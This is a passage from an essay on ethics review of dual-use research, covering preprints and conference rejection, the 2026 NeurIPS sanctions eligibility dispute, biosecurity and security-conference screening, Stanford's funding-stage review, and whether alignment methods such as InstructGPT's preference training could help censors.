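Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that 1,934 of the 5,361 papers submitted to ICML in 2021, or 36%, were on arXiv before the end of review. Authors had posted 918 of them in the month before the deadline and the rest earlier. For older rounds of ICLR, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that about 20% of papers were posted before the decision. Both figures are at least five years old, and they are minimums for how many papers eventually became public because they exclude papers posted on other sites or after a rejection.

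Some venues have restricted preprints to protect anonymous review. When Rastogi and colleagues wrote, ACL barred authors from posting preprints from a month before the deadline until the end of review, and one IEEE networking conference barred them from posting until acceptance. Such rules can delay access to a paper, but authors have no further reason to follow them after a rejection.

ArXiv does not screen for dual-use harms either. Its moderators check papers before announcing them, mainly for scholarly standards, originality, format and subject. They can decline anything at their discretion, but their published grounds do not include misuse or dual use. The closest is a rule against images likely to cause egregious offence. An announced paper becomes part of the permanent record, though arXiv reserves the right to remove content. Its recent sanctions concern reliability. CERN Courier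 (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked language-model text, such as text with invented references, risk a year's suspension.

A conference has more control over how much attention a paper gets. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had already seen their assigned papers outside any reviewing. For papers with a preprint, reviewers said yes in only 8.4% of 7,594 responses, although they worked on similar subjects. The figure was 10.9% for papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7.2% for the rest. Most preprints evidently reach few of the people who might be interested, and acceptance at a large conference brings readers as well as prestige.

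Rejection matters less to a determined reader. A ministry's engineers who want a cheaper way to make a chatbot refuse questions will search for one, and they need only one copy of the paper. A busy safety team that relies on conference programmes to find new work might miss it. Rejection could therefore hinder the censor less than the people the paper was meant to help.

Even the loss of prestige may be temporary. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They found 427 in other venues, 177 only on arXiv and 76 elsewhere online. The most common destination was AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions, which left almost no time for new research. The most cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

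*Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to critiques, gives two examples of rejected work that later succeeded. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected a paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Ten years later, it rejected a paper that went on to win a best paper award at ICLR 2025. The senior author of that paper said its key contributions had not changed significantly in between. As far as is known, neither rejection had anything to do with ethics, but an author turned down on ethical grounds could also submit the paper elsewhere.

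Rejection does sometimes keep work from becoming public. Cortes and Lawrence found no trace of 584 of the 1,264 rejected papers, about 46%. Many were probably weak, and preprints may have been less common then, but some authors must have given up. A conference that consistently refused a certain kind of work might also discourage researchers from starting it, since their careers depend on acceptances, but this would do little to contain a method already on arXiv.

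### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would confidentially state the category of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern afresh. Technical reviewers and area chairs would not see the previous venue, scores or review. The earlier judgement would not bind the new conference.

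Conferences have good reason to keep a paper's earlier rejection secret from reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, ran a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers, mostly students, assessed 19 machine learning papers. Reviewers told that a paper had previously been rejected scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). Experienced reviewers might be less affected, but novices make up a large part of the reviewer pool.

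Authors already worry that a public rejection will bias reviewers against a resubmitted paper. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences. Of those asked to rank the effects of publishing rejected papers and their reviews, 41% put bias against resubmissions first. About 30% said they sometimes avoided fully open conferences, and of the 411 who explained why, 235 mentioned this bias. If only some conferences required authors to disclose earlier flags, those whose papers had been flagged could submit to the others.

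Keeping the secret would also be difficult. If an ethics review appeared on a paper that nobody at NeurIPS had flagged, the technical reviewers and area chair could guess that the paper had been submitted to another conference first. NeurIPS could disguise these cases by sending some unflagged papers to ethics review, but that would take more of the volunteers' time. NeurIPS would also need an exception to its current advice that reviewers not seek out a paper's previous reviews.

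There are precedents for disclosing rejections, though not for disclosing ethics flags. Stelmakh and colleagues report that in 2020 NeurIPS required authors resubmitting rejected papers to declare what they had changed, and that IJCAI, another AI conference, required them to attach the earlier reviews in full. A voluntary scheme seems unlikely to work, since a conference on functional programming dropped its option to upload past reviews after no author used it.

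Enforcement would be uneven. Anyone can check whether ICLR flagged a paper, but for a NeurIPS flag the new conference would have to trust the authors or arrange for NeurIPS to share confidential records. Authors whose paper was flagged by mistake would also have to rebut the flag at each new venue, which could be a substantial burden on people who had done nothing wrong.

Disclosure would still fix a weakness, since a second committee often overlooks a concern that the first one noticed. If one reviewer had spotted the censorship problem in the three researchers' paper, disclosure would have required the next conference to consider it, even if that conference only asked for a paragraph about it.

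Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before the main experiments, as a condition of submitting the full paper later. Like review at the funding stage, this would happen while authors can still change their plans. It would best suit problems of consent and data collection. But researchers in the field often post results months before a conference decides on them, so a compulsory early review would give some of them a reason to skip the conference and publish only the preprint.

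## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of 2026, a case of sorting by institution

In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would refuse papers from institutions under American sanctions, whatever their topic. Four days later it withdrew most of the rule. The rule was meant to comply with the law, and the NeurIPS handbook lists institutional eligibility separately from the Code of Ethics. But the episode tested whether a large conference can exclude papers by a fixed rule and what happens when many of its authors object, neither of which ethics review has tested.

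### Four days in March

In its 2026 handbook, published on 23 March, NeurIPS stated that US law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. To identify those institutions, it linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. The tool covers several lists, one of which includes the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, as *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for people who work in AI, points out. Huawei had previously sponsored NeurIPS, according to Reuters. The Wire China also names SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies affected.

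On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a society of computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or serve as reviewers or area chairs. Some people outside China also refused to work for the conference. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for it that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). She did not work at a listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country.

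On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also stopped recognising papers accepted there as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for projects it funds (CAST, *Statement*, 2026).

NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards, as Baptista reported for Reuters the same day. On its home page, NeurIPS (2026) explains that the search tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blames a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. It says it never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required.

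The timing suggests that the boycott at least hurried the correction. NeurIPS might have dropped the rule anyway, since a legal error of this size might have come to light without a boycott, and researchers in several countries were complaining. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* also attributes the correction to several causes, including legal criticism and the foundation's concern for its reputation.

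### Two lists with different legal effects

The NeurIPS Foundation is a nonprofit registered in California, so US sanctions law applies to it even when the conference meets in Australia. The law's requirements depend on which list an institution is on.

| List | US department | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Freezes assets and bars Americans from any transaction with those listed, including providing services |
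| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex companies (non-SDN) | Treasury | Bars Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities |
| Entity List | Commerce | Subjects those listed to export controls |

Huawei and SMIC are on the second list, which bars American funds from buying their shares but does not restrict reviewing a paper. The search tool displayed the first two lists together, and the handbook treated anyone who appeared in the tool as off limits.

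The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* excludes only SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with one. Submissions from institutions in the non-SDN category are expressly welcome, so Huawei's researchers could submit again.

Some coverage of the rule confused the lists. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) puts Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) also describes the March rule as a ban on SDNs and counts about 873 Chinese entities among them, a number that may belong to a different list. If it is roughly right for the SDN list, the corrected rule still excludes many Chinese organisations, although Baptista describes that list as one the US often uses against militants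 and drug traffickers. NeurIPS's corrected page also contains an error, placing OFAC in the State Department when it is part of the Treasury.

It is also unclear how much of the corrected rule the law requires. NeurIPS says that US law prohibits it from reviewing an SDN's paper. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* agrees that the foundation cannot legally provide services to an SDN, but notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a service.

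Earlier decisions give only partial guidance. OFAC once ruled that journals would need the government's permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. According to The Transmitter, it reversed that ruling in 2004, allowing journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Cuba and Sudan. That decision concerned countries, whereas the SDN list names individual people and organisations. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, on conditions such as no payments and no technical assistance. Peer review goes further than letting someone speak, because reviewers tell authors how to improve their work. US law also exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, but the exemption covers finished works and may not extend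 to help in producing them.

A conference that is unsure what the law allows could ask the government. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. The foundation has good reason to be cautious, since it would be penalized if it misjudged the law. But the first version of the rule was too cautious and excluded companies that the law allowed NeurIPS to serve.

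### The precedent of IEEE and Huawei

A similar dispute arose in 2019, after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. IEEE, a large professional society that publishes journals and runs conferences, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. The China Computer Federation responded much as it did to the NeurIPS rule in 2026.

In 2019, the Commerce Department settled the matter by clarifying that export controls, which contain an explicit exception for fundamental research, did not cover peer review. OFAC issued no such clarification in 2026. Instead, the NeurIPS foundation revised its own view of what it had to do. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers this solution more fragile than the 2019 one, because the foundation could change its mind again if OFAC became stricter.

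IEEE had kept Huawei's employees from judging other people's papers, whereas NeurIPS would have refused to consider papers by Huawei's researchers, including those written with colleagues at universities.

### The reasons each side gave

NeurIPS defended the principle of complying with sanctions throughout, and apologised only for going further than the law required. It described its corrected policy as consistent with those of IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and earlier NeurIPS conferences. Baptista also reports that the conference had previously excluded only SDNs, but Caixin presents the March handbook as the first to tie submissions explicitly to sanctions. Both could be right if NeurIPS had followed the narrower rule in earlier years without explicitly telling authors.

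CAST objected to the principle of applying a list that one country had drawn up alone. It accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" and distorting academic fairness. A shorter list does not resolve that objection, because the US government still decides who is on it and Chinese researchers have little say in how the conference responds. In 2025 the foundation's public list of board members included nobody from an institution in mainland China, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*.

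CAST's position has a weakness too. It protested against political interference in science by telling researchers that papers at one conference would count for less, regardless of their quality. A former area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers.

CAST's sanction applies only to one year's conference and to applications for CAST's own projects. Authors also have a way around it, because CAST will still recognise a paper's academic influence if one of China's national societies has fairly evaluated it. The greater effect may come from universities and funders that follow CAST's lead, or from researchers who expect them to.

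### What the boycott could cost the conference

NeurIPS depends on its authors to serve as volunteer reviewers and area chairs as well as to submit papers. It reported having 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs in 2025, but it does not publish their nationalities.

China's share of the papers is large, but estimates differ. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes roughly 12% to 15% of accepted papers to institutions in mainland China. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, a tool that tracks the industry, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Both can be true only if the American share was below 15%, which is hard to believe, so the estimate of 12% to 15% is probably too low or counts papers differently. ACM reports that 40% of the 40,000 articles it published last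 year had corresponding authors based in China, double the share in 2020. A sample analysed by The Economist suggests that about half of the papers at NeurIPS 2025 involved someone with a Chinese academic background, but many of these people work abroad and don't need CAST's money.

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing reviewers would hurt a conference more than losing papers, because it can accept a larger share of the remaining submissions but cannot easily replace reviewers. This is only partly convincing. If Chinese researchers stopped both submitting and reviewing, as the China Computer Federation asked, there would be fewer papers to review as well as fewer reviewers. The strain on reviewing would come from people who refused to review while their colleagues kept submitting, and Tan's announcement shows that some researchers outside China were ready to do that.

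NeurIPS quickly dropped the part of the rule that the law had never required. It kept the exclusion of SDNs, since dropping that could have exposed the foundation to penalties. The case therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a large group of authors can pressure a conference into dropping a restriction it doesn't legally need. Nobody knows whether NeurIPS would have kept the broader rule if it had believed in it on its merits.

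### Submissions and attendance after the apology

The apology did not end the boycott. The Wire China reported in April that CAST was standing by its decision and that researchers were still debating whether to submit before the May deadline. One said he was torn because his collaborators, in different regions and companies, had different priorities. National scientific bodies, including CAST, had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive.

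The number of people who stayed away is unknown. NeurIPS does not seem to have published a total for main-track submissions in 2026 or a breakdown by country. The available counts suggest no general collapse. In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase on the previous year. The track for position papers, which argue for a view, received 969 submissions, up from roughly 700 in 2025, its pilot year. These numbers are weak evidence about China, because a rise elsewhere could hide a fall there. Detection software also flagged every part of 273 position papers as AI-generated (NeurIPS, 2026), so some of that track's growth may come from authors who can now produce papers with very little effort.

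Even a main-track total would be hard to interpret. Submissions grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025. If that growth had continued and half of the authors in mainland China had stayed away, the total would still have risen by about 9% if mainland authors normally supply 15% of submissions, but fallen by about 6% if they supply 40%. A modest increase would therefore be compatible with quite a successful boycott, and only a count by institution could show whether the boycott had succeeded.

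Attendance will be just as hard to interpret. NeurIPS has scheduled the 2026 meeting for 6 to 13 December, with its main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris. The 2025 meeting took place in San Diego and Mexico City. Chinese researchers who have trouble getting American visas may find Sydney easier to reach, which would offset some of the effect of losing CAST's travel money. Registration has also reopened to the public for the places left after NeurIPS dealt with author reservations and the waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta.

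Some researchers at Chinese institutions stayed on to help run the conference. The organising committee listed on the NeurIPS home page includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist also on the committee, used the episode to argue for a more equal system of academic evaluation, writing that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

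If Chinese conferences do become good substitutes, both sides will lose leverage. Exclusion from NeurIPS would matter less to a researcher in Beijing, and a Chinese boycott would be a weaker threat to a conference that fewer Chinese researchers attended. Collaboration between China and the United States in AI was already declining. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that it peaked in 2019.

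### Excluding authors without excluding readers

A rule about institutions is much easier to apply than one that requires judging a paper's effects. NeurIPS requires every author to list their current affiliations on OpenReview, its reviewing site, and can reject a paper without review if a profile is out of date. Staff can compare those affiliations with a government list. Two people making that comparison should nearly always reach the same answer, whereas two committees that checked the same papers for ethical problems in 2021 mostly flagged different papers.

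Some cases would still require judgement. The profile must include part-time work, including consulting for as little as one day a week. NeurIPS does not explain whether a professor who consults for a listed company counts as "affiliated" with it, or what happens to a paper with nine eligible authors and one ineligible author. But these are questions about employment, which somebody can answer with documents. NeurIPS also did not have to decide which institutions were dangerous, because the US government had already done so. A conference that wanted to exclude institutions for practising censorship would have to draw up its own list and defend it.

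Such a list would do little to stop censors from benefiting from research. The sanctions rule restricted who could submit papers but not who could read them. Suppose the three researchers with the cheaper way to train a chatbot to refuse requests work at a university in Toronto. They would pass any check of their affiliations, and the ministry that wants to suppress discussion of a massacre would find their method in the published proceedings. Under the first version of the rule, a team at Huawei with a new test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could not have submitted it. They could have posted it as a preprint, but without the reviewers' criticism or the attention that acceptance brings.

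## How biology journals, security conferences and funding panels screen risky work

Biology journals, computer security conferences and a funding programme at Stanford University have tried to judge the possible effects of the research itself, whereas the sanctions rule sorted papers by their authors' employers.

### Biology journals and the bird flu papers

In 2001 Australian scientists working on a contraceptive for rodents reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even immunised mice. Others feared that the same technique could make smallpox deadlier. After the anthrax letters in the United States later that year, officials began to ask whether published biology could help terrorists. In 2003 an informal group of 32 journal editors, most of them based in America, agreed on voluntary guidelines. Under these, as Rappert (2014) explains in *Why has Not There been More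 Research of Concern?*, editors would review manuscripts for security risks, ask for changes where necessary, and reject a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the potential benefit to society.

Editors rarely used these powers. After the American Society for Microbiology adopted the guidelines, its journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions (0.04%) as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 52 of 9,122 papers over harmful applications, a share about fifteen times as large as Nature's, though their category was much broader.

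The low counts could mean that dangerous manuscripts are rare or that journals fail to recognise them, and there is some evidence for both. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a check of 734 research registration documents at the US National Institutes of Health. Investigators initially flagged 1.6%, but on closer review found no project whose results someone could readily use to harm the public. In a separate survey, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Rappert finds the low counts remarkable because after 2001 the United States spent billions on biodefence research, the kind of work most likely to cause concern.

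The best-known attempt to withhold details began in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a security-cleared panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals leave out key details and share them only with researchers who needed them.

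The journals and the researchers agreed, although no law required them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government explain in writing how responsible scientists could get the missing details. This proved too difficult. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the details, because one team worked in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. Under a 1985 directive, the US government could only classify basic research or let scientists publish it freely, unless export controls applied. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classification was impractical by then because the teams had done the work in the open.

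In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts, which included more detail on how the viruses spread, and the board reversed its recommendation. Its members now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. One of them, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that they had also found they "couldn't make redaction work". *Nature* published its paper on 2 May, more than four months after the board had asked for cuts.

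The board could not find a way to give the details to the right people while keeping them from the wrong ones, even though the conditions for withholding a result could hardly have been better. The hazard was a known virus, the advisers had access to secret information, and the authors and editors cooperated.

Other famous disputes also ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, another strain of bird flu and synthetic horsepox, all of which the editors and their advisers decided to publish. In 2005 the US health department asked a journal not to publish a study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The journal published it, arguing that the public should know about the danger. Editors have also persuaded authors several times to remove or change details, so refusals are not a complete measure of what editors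 do.

Biologists can now also post their work on preprint servers without a journal, but one analysis, cited in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), found that 68% of servers did some screening before posting. *The Story behind the Science*, an account from January 2026 by people who run bioRxiv and medRxiv, says that both servers decline papers that might jeopardise public health measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic they also refused every paper that proposed a treatment based on computer predictions alone, partly out of concern about runs on common drugs. A moderator can apply a rule like that without estimating how dangerous each paper is, but it also excludes some harmless papers.

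### Security conferences and the duty to warn

Computer security researchers face a dual-use problem whenever they find a flaw in software in use. They usually respond with coordinated disclosure, which means warning whoever maintains the software and allowing time for a repair before publishing. ACL Rolling Review's ethics committee recommended this practice for attacks on language models. The delay is worthwhile because a repair makes the paper much less useful to attackers.

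Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 for *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. They found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing a vulnerability. Disclosure can be difficult for authors, for example when it is hard to work out which developers are responsible for open-source software or to find their email addresses.

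Most of the papers (839, or 73%) did not discuss ethics. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 (88%) did, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Most papers without a discussion contained theory, proofs, better system designs or new ways of detecting vulnerabilities. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that better ways of finding flaws could also help attackers. However, researchers who develop such a method have no particular flaw to warn anyone about.

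The three researchers who have a cheaper way to train a chatbot to refuse requests are in the same position. Nobody maintains preference training the way a company maintains its software, and no fix would stop a censor from using the method while still letting a safety team use it. Delaying their paper by three months would only postpone the censor's access to it.

Security conferences began setting up ethics committees after a study tested whether an attacker could slip flawed code into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The researchers experimented on the project without its developers' consent, and their institutional review board decided that this was not research on human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it amid the controversy.

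By 2024 three of the four conferences described a research ethics committee in their calls for papers, and all four could reject unethical work. Discussing ethics was optional that year, but one of the four, USENIX Security, made it compulsory for 2025 and gave authors an extra page for it. Security conferences have sometimes published a questionable paper with a record of the committee's concerns, which warns readers and gives later authors a precedent.

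Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, including reviewers and members of ethics committees. Most of those who had dealt with the committees found them helpful, but several complained of inconsistent or rigid judgements. One objected that colleagues who insist ethics are clear-cut might condemn an attack on an American company's firewall but approve of breaching the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. There may be good reasons to treat the two differently, but a reviewer who does so must decide which controls deserve protection, and the conferences' rules give little help with that decision. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics and worked in only six countries, so their accounts can't establish how often reviewers disagree in this way.

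Some interviewees thought review came too late. One asked what a conference could do about a finished study except tell its authors to publish it elsewhere. Many wanted a field-wide body that researchers could consult while designing a study, but it was unclear who would staff or fund it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) more modestly proposes that a conference or professional society recruit a pool of experts to advise authors.

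### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford has moved ethics review to the funding stage. Under US rules, institutional review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying research, so they decline to examine many AI projects. In 2020, Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Its main partner is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which does not release grant money until the review is complete.

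*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how a research institute reviews the societal risks of proposals before funding them. Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how the research design will address them. The institute judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and political science. At least two panellists read each proposal, including one from outside its field. The panel then recommends funding or asks the applicants to respond to its concerns. It can eventually recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

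In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones (29%). Panellists raised ethical issues that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 small grants. The panel eventually supported every project.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77% for that figure, so the true share could be well under half. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change, including one who had reframed a project about buildings around privacy. Another six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to influence their work.

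The Stanford figure of four out of sixteen, or 25%, is not clearly better than the 17% of traceable ICLR papers in which Nishi and colleagues found a change to the research itself after an ethics flag. The two figures are hard to compare because the Stanford one comes from researchers describing their own plans. Bernstein and colleagues also had no comparison group. They add that they did not know what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied to this programme because of the review.

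The panel seems to have considered powerful users more directly than the analyses of conference statements did. Bernstein and colleagues counted mass surveillance by an authoritarian government as an example of dual use. Applicants raised dual use in 10 of the 35 small proposals, and panellists raised it in their responses to 8.

One of these proposals came from a team developing remote sensing models for environmental work. The applicants warned that intelligence agencies and armies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance. They argued that such states already had the resources to build their own, and promised to work only on environmental applications. The panellists replied that naming a malicious use does not prevent it, and that the argument assumed bad actors would find other data more attractive. They suggested studying how people in each area were already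 being watched, but recommended funding without asking for a response. The three researchers could make the same argument about censors, and their proposal would probably be funded too.

Sometimes the review led to more work on the risk. A team planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised, from examples in the form, that others could use it to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and came back for help. In response, the organisers developed advice on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. According to Hadly, who wrote about it for HAI, the resulting framework suggests protocols for stopping a project when its risks outweigh its benefits.

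Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals by over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of the institute's projects. The institute still requires a one-page statement in its call for *2026 Seed Grants*. But the people who run the review wrote the 2024 report, and they don't say how many projects changed or whether researchers kept their promises. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation.

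### The case for reviewing earlier

The main argument for early review is that researchers can still change their plans. One Stanford interviewee thought the panel's comments could have improved the project, but the researcher had already collected the data they concerned. Early review also happens before there is a manuscript to contain, so it avoids the problem that the H5N1 board could not solve. For this reason, under the US government's 2012 policy on dual-use biology, funding agencies had to check proposals and current projects. If researchers could not produce an acceptable plan for reducing the risk, an agency could refuse funding, classify the work or ask them to leave out details.

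Review at the funding stage reaches researchers who would never volunteer for it, and gives them a reason to cooperate because the funder can withhold money. Nishi and colleagues and some security researchers want conferences to start review earlier too, but a conference has no money to withhold and can only threaten to reject a paper that doesn't exist yet.

But applicants have reasons to play down risks. In the Stanford review's early rounds, many applicants described possible harms and then argued that these were unlikely, so the organisers began asking what they would do about each one. Prunkl and colleagues say that in ordinary grant applications, funders ask about benefits to the public and give applicants little incentive to mention harm. One exception was a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a register of possible risks with their proposals.

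Funding review also misses a lot of research. The 2012 policy did not apply to work the government hadn't funded, and a company that pays for its own research never submits a proposal to a university panel. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to decisions about hiring staff or interns. That might work in a company that wanted it, but the company would be reviewing its own plans.

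The harder problem is that nobody knows at the proposal stage what a project will find. The three researchers might apply for money to study why chatbots give inconsistent answers and discover the cheaper training method along the way. Stanford planned to re-examine projects each year, which would help if researchers reported such a discovery. The panel would then review a finished method, much as a conference does.

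### Named hazards and general methods

The three systems differ in when they act, but they also differ in how precisely screeners can say what they are looking for.

| | Biology journals | Security conferences | Stanford's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the research, before publication | After the research; authors should warn software owners before publishing | Before the grant money arrives |
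| Hazard | Usually a known pathogen or toxin | A particular flaw in a particular system, or harm done during the study | Any risk to society |
| Screeners | Editors, who may consult security experts | Security researchers, with an ethics committee for flagged papers | Academics from several fields |
| Power to withhold | Can ask for cuts or refuse a paper, but authors can go elsewhere | Can reject a paper; authors control the delay before disclosure | Can hold up money and recommend against funding; cannot stop publication |

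Biology and computer security have the most specific hazards. The 2012 biology policy named 15 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. Reviewers were to look for research that involved a listed pathogen or toxin and could produce a listed effect. They might disagree about a particular experiment, but they could start by checking which organism the researchers planned to use. In security, an unpatched flaw is just as specific because someone can test whether an attack works and whether a repair stops it.

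People in biology and computer security largely agree about what counts as harm. Hardly anyone defends spreading Ebola, and a software company rarely wants strangers to break into its product. The disputes are mostly about whether publishing a result would help attackers more than defenders.

Even so, biologists have struggled to define which research needs extra scrutiny. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) argue in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use label did not clearly identify it. Screeners may also lack the knowledge to judge a hazard that has been identified. Neither the mousepox researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, so they could not properly assess how much the result would help an attacker.

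Training methods are harder to screen by their effects than virus research is. A screener could list "reducing the number of human comparisons needed to train a chatbot" as an effect of concern, but that would also flag work on making chatbots refuse to help with weapons. People also disagree about which results are harmful. A biologist and a health minister would agree that a deadlier virus is dangerous, but a ministry that censors its citizens would say that a chatbot trained to censor was working properly.

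Biology also has general methods, which lists of pathogens don't cover. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp thinks reviewers would probably not have flagged the thesis, since Galston wrote nothing about military tactics.

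## What alignment papers show about whom they help

Most alignment methods are general, like Galston's plant chemicals. Reading a few papers closely gives a better idea of how much each would help a team trying to prevent a catastrophe, and how much it would help a state censor.

### InstructGPT and its raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and an early demonstration of training on human preferences. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and compared the model's outputs, and the researchers used these judgements to adjust GPT-3.

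Adjusting the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to build GPT-3. This doesn't include the raters' work. The model also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although the new training data contained very little of either.

A developer worried about catastrophe needs both results, because companies are more likely to adopt safety training that costs little, and no team of raters can check every situation a model will encounter. A censor also needs them, because citizens will ask about a forbidden massacre in dialects and indirect phrasings that no rater has seen.

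Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose preferences they trained into the model. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the technique can align a model to a particular group of people for a particular application, not that they chose the right people. A ministry that wanted to train a model on its own preferences would need nothing more from the paper than that technique.

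"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" warns in its section on broader impacts that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, for example to produce misinformation or abuse. The section also says that a company that controls all access to its model gains power, because it decides which uses to allow. Earlier, the paper mentions that the same techniques can train a model to refuse certain instructions. It doesn't connect this to the company's power, so the impacts section never considers a developer that trains a model to refuse questions people have good reason to ask.

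In its 2022 checklist guidelines, NeurIPS told authors to point out any "direct path" to a negative application. Under this advice, a paper that improves generative models might mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. InstructGPT falls somewhere between these examples. Both concern people making fakes, and neither pushed authors to consider a government using its own chatbot.

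### Constitutional AI

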